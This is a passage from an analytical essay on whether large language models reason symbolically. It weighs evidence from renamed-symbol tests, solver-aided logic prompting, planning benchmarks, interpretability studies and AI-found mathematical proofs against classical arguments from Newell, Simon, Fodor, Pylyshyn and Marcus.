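where each variable is a position from 1 to 5. The solver would treat the names x and y in exactly the same way. The translation still requires learned meaning, because the model has to know that "to the right of" corresponds to a higher number. But it doesn't need to know anything about books. A model could translate "Every blarg is a zimon" without knowing either noun, as long as it understands "every" and "is". Most renamed problems keep such structural words, so replacing the nouns removes little of the meaning that translation needs.

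Across five sets of logic problems, this method improved accuracy by an average of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting. The advantage grew with the number of reasoning steps, as one would expect, since a solver does not make more mistakes in a longer derivation.

Translation errors differ from errors in a chain of thought. If a formula breaks the rules of the notation, the solver returns an error message and the model can try again. But if the model writes "blue_book < yellow_book" by mistake, the formula is well formed, so the solver returns no error message and correctly derives the consequences of the wrong premise. In another example sentence, Xena and "exactly three other technicians" repair radios, which makes four people in total. If the model overlooked "other", its translation would give three, and the solver would again return no error message.

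### Logical symbols inside the chain of thought

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, left the derivation to the language model but gave its chain of thought a formal layout. Their prompts number the rules and keep a list of known facts, called KB for "knowledge base". Suppose Rule 2 states that anyone who is round likes the squirrel. The chain then runs roughly like this:

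1. KB = {the cow is round}
2. F(KB(the cow is round), Rule 2) => the cow likes the squirrel
3. KB = {the cow is round, the cow likes the squirrel}
4. Validate(the cow likes the squirrel) = True

F stands for applying a rule to facts. The facts stay in English, so this method adds symbols around the familiar words without replacing them.

The table shows accuracy with an ordinary chain of thought and then with the formal layout. LogicalDeduction problems involve working out the order of several objects, and FOLIO contains expert-written problems about real-world topics.

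| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 → 68.7 | 74.0 → 89.0 | 58.0 → 59.3 | 56.9 → 55.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 77.0 | 97.2 → 97.8 | 81.7 → 86.3 | 74.0 → 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 → 77.1 | 91.0 → 100 | 73.3 → 86.3 | 67.7 → 74.5 |
| GPT-4 with Logic-LM | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 78.9 |

GPT-4's scores with an ordinary chain of thought and with Logic-LM come from earlier studies, so small differences in that part of the table mean little. Logic-LM's low score on PrOntoQA is still surprising, because the English is simple. A solver makes no mistakes in deduction, so most of the errors presumably arose in translating the English into formal notation. Moving the derivation to a solver can therefore lower accuracy on problems that the model could have solved alone.

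Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drops on FOLIO to outside knowledge. In a problem about the tennis player Djokovic, the model's ordinary chain of thought added that he is famous and an athlete, which the prompt did not state, while the formal layout kept the model to the supplied rules. This explanation is doubtful as a general account because GPT-4 did better on FOLIO with the formal layout, and better still with Logic-LM, whose solver can use only the translated premises. Smaller models may instead have had trouble fitting FOLIO's more complicated sentences into the layout.

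The large gains on ProofWriter may not come from the logical symbols either, because the layout also gives the model a record of what it has derived. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed that record. Comparing this layout with the same record in plain English would show how much the notation contributes.

The model still has to match "the cow is round" to "anyone who is round" by itself. In the ordinary chains of thought that Nguyen and colleagues examined, models invented rules, reasoned in circles or applied a rule without checking all its conditions. The formal layout made these errors less common, but a solver given a correct translation cannot make them.

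## Whether the evidence rules out genuine symbolic reasoning

Many models do well on a problem in familiar words and badly on the same problem with new names. Sceptics infer that something other than symbolic reasoning produced the right answers. Their argument has three steps:

1. A system that reasons symbolically gives the same answer, apart from the names, when someone consistently renames the symbols in a problem.
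2. Language models do not.
3. Therefore, language models do not reason symbolically.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion may be broader than the evidence. GPT-4's poor results on renamed family relations show at most that it did not reason symbolically about those relations. A system can follow rules on one task and rely on association on another, and even text-davinci-003 could often continue a pattern in random tokens.

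### Three standards for symbolic reasoning

Whether symbolic reasoning requires invariance depends on how strict the requirement is and whether it applies to answers or to the process behind them:

| Standard | What it requires | What would show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect invariance | Renaming never changes the answer | One renaming that changes it |
| Invariance within limits | Renaming makes no difference if the system has enough memory and time | A gap that remains however much memory and time the system has |
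| Operations on variables | The internal process applies rules to roles that any symbol can fill | A process that needs a separate association for each symbol |

Perfect invariance is close to the way conventional computers treat symbols. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system as a machine that creates and changes expressions made of symbols, which are physical patterns such as marks on a tape. They required that "a symbol may be used to designate any expression whatsoever", so nothing about the mark "aunt" ties it to aunts. They traced the idea to formal logic, which treated mathematics as a game with meaningless tokens. But they expected intelligent action from such systems only "within some limits of speed and complexity", so their theory is compatible with imperfect performance.

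Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, give a reason to allow for such limits. English speakers easily understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", but most struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". They attribute such difficulties to limited memory and attention rather than a missing rule, because people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. A chain of thought is the nearest thing a language model has to pencil and paper, so a fair test of invariance within limits has to let the model write one.

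They also made an argument against neural networks that applies less well to language models. A conventional machine can be given more memory by lengthening its tape, without changing how it works. Adding memory to a network of the 1980s meant adding units, which changed the network itself. A language model reads back what it has written, so each token adds memory without changing the weights, until the text reaches the model's maximum input length.

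Operations on variables are central to what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a classical system. Such a system can have a rule for inferring P from "P and Q", whatever P and Q are. The same rule lets it infer "(A or B or C)" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". A network could also get from "A and B" to "A" through a link between two units, but it would need another link to get from "C and D" to "C".

Gary Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a copying exercise. Someone sees even binary numbers, which all end in 0, copied unchanged, such as 0100 and 1010. Asked to copy 1111, people answer 1111, but a simple network trained on the same examples answers 1110, because its unit for the last digit has learned only to produce 0. People seem to have learned the rule "copy x, whatever x is". Marcus concluded that a network would have to implement operations on variables to follow such a rule,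 but he did not rule out that one could.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A table listing every problem under every possible renaming would be perfectly invariant without applying any rules to variables, while a system that does apply such rules might occasionally confuse r1 with r2 and so not be perfectly invariant. Test scores alone therefore can't show whether a model operates on variables. *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)* similarly contrasts language models with SOAR, a program that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. Nothing in a language model's design or training explicitly encourages it to work this way, yet its outputs "resemble human symbolic reasoning". That resemblance is not enough to meet a standard that concerns how the outputs are produced.

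Fodor and Pylyshyn also point out that a classical machine may behave differently when one statement replaces another with the same meaning, because it works on the form of expressions. This matters for interpreting QwQ's results on programs with swapped operators, where it did far better when the rules were in one notation than in the other. The two notations differ in structure as well as in their symbols, so this gap is a serious weakness but not a failure of renaming invariance.

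### People fail the strictest test too

The content of a problem affects people's reasoning too. They accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and they find the Wason card problem much easier when it concerns drinking ages. If any such effect rules out symbolic reasoning, then people don't reason symbolically, and the effect can't show that models lack something people have. Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this problem because they wanted to explain how a machine could reason coherently at all, and never claimed that human thought was "supremely logical".

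Sceptics can reply that people can learn to set content aside. A student who knows what "valid" means can replace words like "whales" and "mammals" in a syllogism with letters, notice a mistake and correct it. On this view, reasoners should be judged by what they can do after instruction and reflection. Time alone is not always enough, since the participants who took longest on Lampinen and colleagues' card task beat chance only when the rules were realistic. But the reply is plausible for people with training in logic or algebra.

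The drawback of this reply is that it replaces perfect invariance with invariance within limits. Models can also become less sensitive to content. Writing out steps nearly removed the content effect in several models, and training on arbitrary labels made others depend much less on familiar labels. In the one direct comparison with people, respelling language puzzles reduced accuracy by almost the same amount for people and reasoning models.

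A sceptic could argue that people can set a familiar meaning aside after a single instruction, without special training, and that a model that reasons symbolically should be able to do the same. The programs with swapped operators come close to testing this, because the prompt states that "+" now subtracts. R1-Llama 70B got almost none of the short programs right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost all of them. Scores for people on the same programs would show how demanding this standard is.

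### How far models are from invariance

"Not invariant" can describe a total loss of accuracy or a barely detectable one. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, these are the shares of its solved tasks that each model lost, on balance, when random strings replaced the names:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% |

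GPT-4.1 solved none of the tasks without the names, as we would expect if it can't use the rules without them, but it had solved only 20 of the 360 tasks to begin with. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 depended on the names a good deal, but they must often have used the rules without them, because guessing would almost never produce a long valid plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 5.7% loss may be due to chance. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another, even with the same names. Such a model is invariant to renaming if the probability of each answer stays the same, apart from the names in it. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model only one attempt per task. Repeated runs of the original tasks would show how much Gemini's score varies without any renaming.

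A good average over random strings doesn't make Gemini invariant, because invariance must hold for all renamings and the average can hide particular names that cause failures. Obadinma and Zhu searched for such names by training a small language model to invent vocabularies. They rewarded it when the target model's plan failed, and gave it an additional reward for names far in meaning from the originals. The resulting names cut planning success by over 70% in some tests and also caused failures in models with other designs. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, the two models in their main tests, are clearly not perfectly invariant.

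The second premise is therefore probably true of every current language model if invariance is meant strictly. If the premise means that models lose most of their ability without familiar names, it was true of GPT-4's planning but is false of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The sceptical argument is valid only if both premises use the same sense of invariance. If that sense is the strict one, the first premise implies that people don't genuinely reason symbolically either. The looser sense is a fair standard, which some models fail and the best models meet on many tasks.

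### What success with new names proves

Success on renamed problems does not prove that a model reasons symbolically either. The model may recognise the original problem behind the new names, or it may make up for the missing meaning with much more computation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight planning domains, including Sokoban. Recognition can't explain most of its success, because in the four domains it never identified, it did almost as well as it had before the renaming. Gemini also had to recognise Sokoban from the relations between the actions and facts, because no word in the renamed prompt mentioned boxes or pushing. It could then plan using what it had learned about the puzzle. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the roles of hostile names, replaced them with everyday words and then planned successfully. Both models first used only the structure, and may then have used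 familiar meanings.

Extra computation is compatible with both perfect invariance, which concerns only answers, and invariance within limits, which expressly allows it. It does suggest that names affect the model's process, since a classical planner takes the same time whatever the names are. But the extra work may also be symbolic. Trying an action, checking its preconditions and backing up is an ordinary way for a symbol system to solve a problem, and this kind of heuristic search was the other main subject of Newell and Simon's lecture.

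A tidy chain of thought also does not show that the model derived its answer that way. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 article by the journalist John Pavlus in *Quanta Magazine*, reviews the evidence. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on their answers. A group at New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable steps. In the maze experiments, small models did better after training on search records from the wrong mazes.

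These results show that a readable derivation is weak evidence of a matching internal process, but not that the process is absent. Some steps with little effect may be checks on a result that was already right, and the other steps did affect the answers. GPT-4, which had no training in using filler, gained nothing when it wrote asterisks in place of the letters it was decoding.

The terms used to describe AI can mislead. Drew McDermott, who later brought renamed problems into the planning competition, complained in 1976 that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed the names were accurate. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether it still seemed to understand anything. Pavlus applies the same warning to "chain of thought" and "reasoning model".

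### The case against symbolic reasoning

Tang and colleagues concluded that models reason mainly through word meanings because GPT-4 and ChatGPT almost never worked out a renamed family rule, and because deleting the supplied rules made little difference when the words were familiar. The faulty English rules weaken the second reason. The first is good evidence about two models from 2023, but it can't support a general claim about language models, because other models now solve long planning tasks written in random strings.

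Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of PlanBench, told Quanta Magazine that models instead perform "approximate retrieval", stitching together material that resembles their training data. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the written steps work like words a person mumbles to jog their memory, and that they can help even if their meaning is irrelevant. He finds it implausible that a model would describe real steps before giving a solution, because its training makes guessing the solution much easier.

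His group's maze experiments support his claims about written steps, but renamed planning tasks are harder for his account to explain. Because the new names were random strings, Gemini could not rely on familiar phrases. Whatever it retrieved must have matched the structure of the actions, and it then had to fit that material to the new names. If this is retrieval, it is hard to see how it differs from applying a stored rule to new symbols, as operations on variables require.

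Kambhampati also thinks models can follow steps only up to a limit set by their training. He cites *The Illusion of Thinking (2025)*, an Apple study that tested models on puzzles of increasing size, for example with more disks or blocks to move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The study varied the puzzles' size but not the names in them, so it is evidence about long derivations, not about dependence on word meanings.

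The result is disputed even as evidence about length. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking (2025)* objects that the study confused limits on output with limits on reasoning and did not check that every puzzle had a solution. It is a weak source because its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Newer models have produced much longer solutions on other tasks, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

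De Leeuw and colleagues go further than Kambhampati and conclude that language models have "no genuine reasoning capacities". They argue that a chain of thought is the same kind of token generation as an answer, and that models neither reflect on their steps nor verify them. Their evidence is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often failed at additions disguised as sentences. But all four of their models did well when the symbols were nonsense strings. The errors show that misleading words can disrupt a calculation, but they don't rule out that the models were calculating. Token generation doesn't rule out symbolic reasoning either, because a system could apply rules to variables while it generates tokens.

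### The case for it

The most direct evidence for operations on variables comes from studies of the network's internals. Yang, Webb and their colleagues found attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that represent a token's role in a pattern largely independently of the token itself, and the model failed when they switched those heads off. The tokens were random, so the model could not have got the answer from familiar meanings. This evidence nearly meets the standard, though only for very short patterns, and the heads' output still contains some information about the token.

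McCoy and colleagues place their results in an old debate in cognitive science. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of thought, except as a rough description. Implementationalists, among whom they count Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, a third view that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1988, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. They leave open what kind of limit this is, but mention more training, more computation, higher numerical precision and less noise as possibilities.

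One reason McCoy and colleagues give is that editing a word or its role inside GPT-OSS changed its answer as predicted 90.3% of the time. That rate is too high for the roles to be irrelevant, but it is weaker evidence that the network's symbols are inexact. Some failures may come from the researchers' equation or from ordinary mistakes, since GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right without any editing. The researchers find more direct support in their test with full stops, where a second network reconstructed sentences better from the equation's tidy vectors than from the model's own vectors.

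McCoy and colleagues also discuss a problem for their view. In earlier research, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network that fully separated words from roles should not make these mistakes. If large models make them too, they may operate on variables reliably with familiar words but much less reliably with new labels.

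Corrêa and colleagues accept that names still help, since every language model that solved any tasks solved fewer after the renaming. But because the best models kept most of their ability, the researchers conclude that these models can solve tasks that require reasoning without matching patterns in the meanings of words. Their results support this modest conclusion.

### Both processes at once

Much of the evidence on both sides fits a model that applies rules to roles but does so more reliably when familiar words fill them. The gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar words would be small on short problems and larger on long ones, where small differences in reliability add up. More written reasoning would usually narrow the gap, and misleading words would often lower accuracy more than meaningless ones. Researchers have found all of these patterns, though not in every model or task.

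McCoy and colleagues suggest that the mixture may be an advantage, because ordinary language needs graded, statistical knowledge as well as rules. Tal Linzen, one of the four researchers on their study, also runs a laboratory that has published results similar to Apple's. He told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. A network can represent roles without applying an algorithm reliably.

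The mixed view is weak because it is consistent with a gap of almost any size. To test it, researchers could find the first mistake in each failed chain of thought on renamed problems. If the model applies rules but loses track of labels, most first mistakes should come from mixing up labels, such as writing r1 for r2. If it lacks the rules, it should draw conclusions that would be wrong under any labels.

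### What AI-found mathematics adds

The strongest evidence that models can produce long formal derivations is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and released it in November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line Lean proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines. Lean checks only whether each step follows by the rules, so consistently renaming every definition would leave the proof valid. The result is very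 hard to reconcile with the view that language models merely copy reasoning steps from their training data, since that data contained no proof of the hypothesis.

It shows much less about whether Claude needed familiar names, because nobody replaced the familiar terms with unfamiliar ones. Claude could draw on what it had learned about terms such as "zeta function" and on a large body of known mathematics. That knowledge may have helped it choose which statements to prove and which methods to try. Lean guarantees that the steps are valid regardless of how the model found them.

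The proof's length is also weak evidence of how reliably a model reasons without help. In a single unchecked attempt, a model that made one mistake in every thousand steps would almost never complete 10,000 steps correctly. But a model that can run Lean as it works can find its mistakes and try again. Even if one in ten of its attempts at a line failed, it would need only about 19 million attempts to write 17 million correct lines. Kambhampati makes a related point in Quanta Magazine, attributing part of the success of leading systems to conventional software that guides and checks them.

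Another result from 2026 may be better evidence of unaided reasoning. In May, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, in one attempt. When Quanta Magazine asked whether a tool such as Lean had checked the work, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't use Lean. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders can't examine the steps, and this problem, too, was stated in its familiar terms.

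Li's renamed proofs show how to test the role of names. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had no significant loss of accuracy on them, but those 68 theorems are elementary. A harder test would replace the names throughout a large library of formal mathematics and ask a model to prove new theorems with it. Mathematicians should attempt some of the same theorems, because they would probably also do worse if "prime" and "zeta function" were replaced with random strings.
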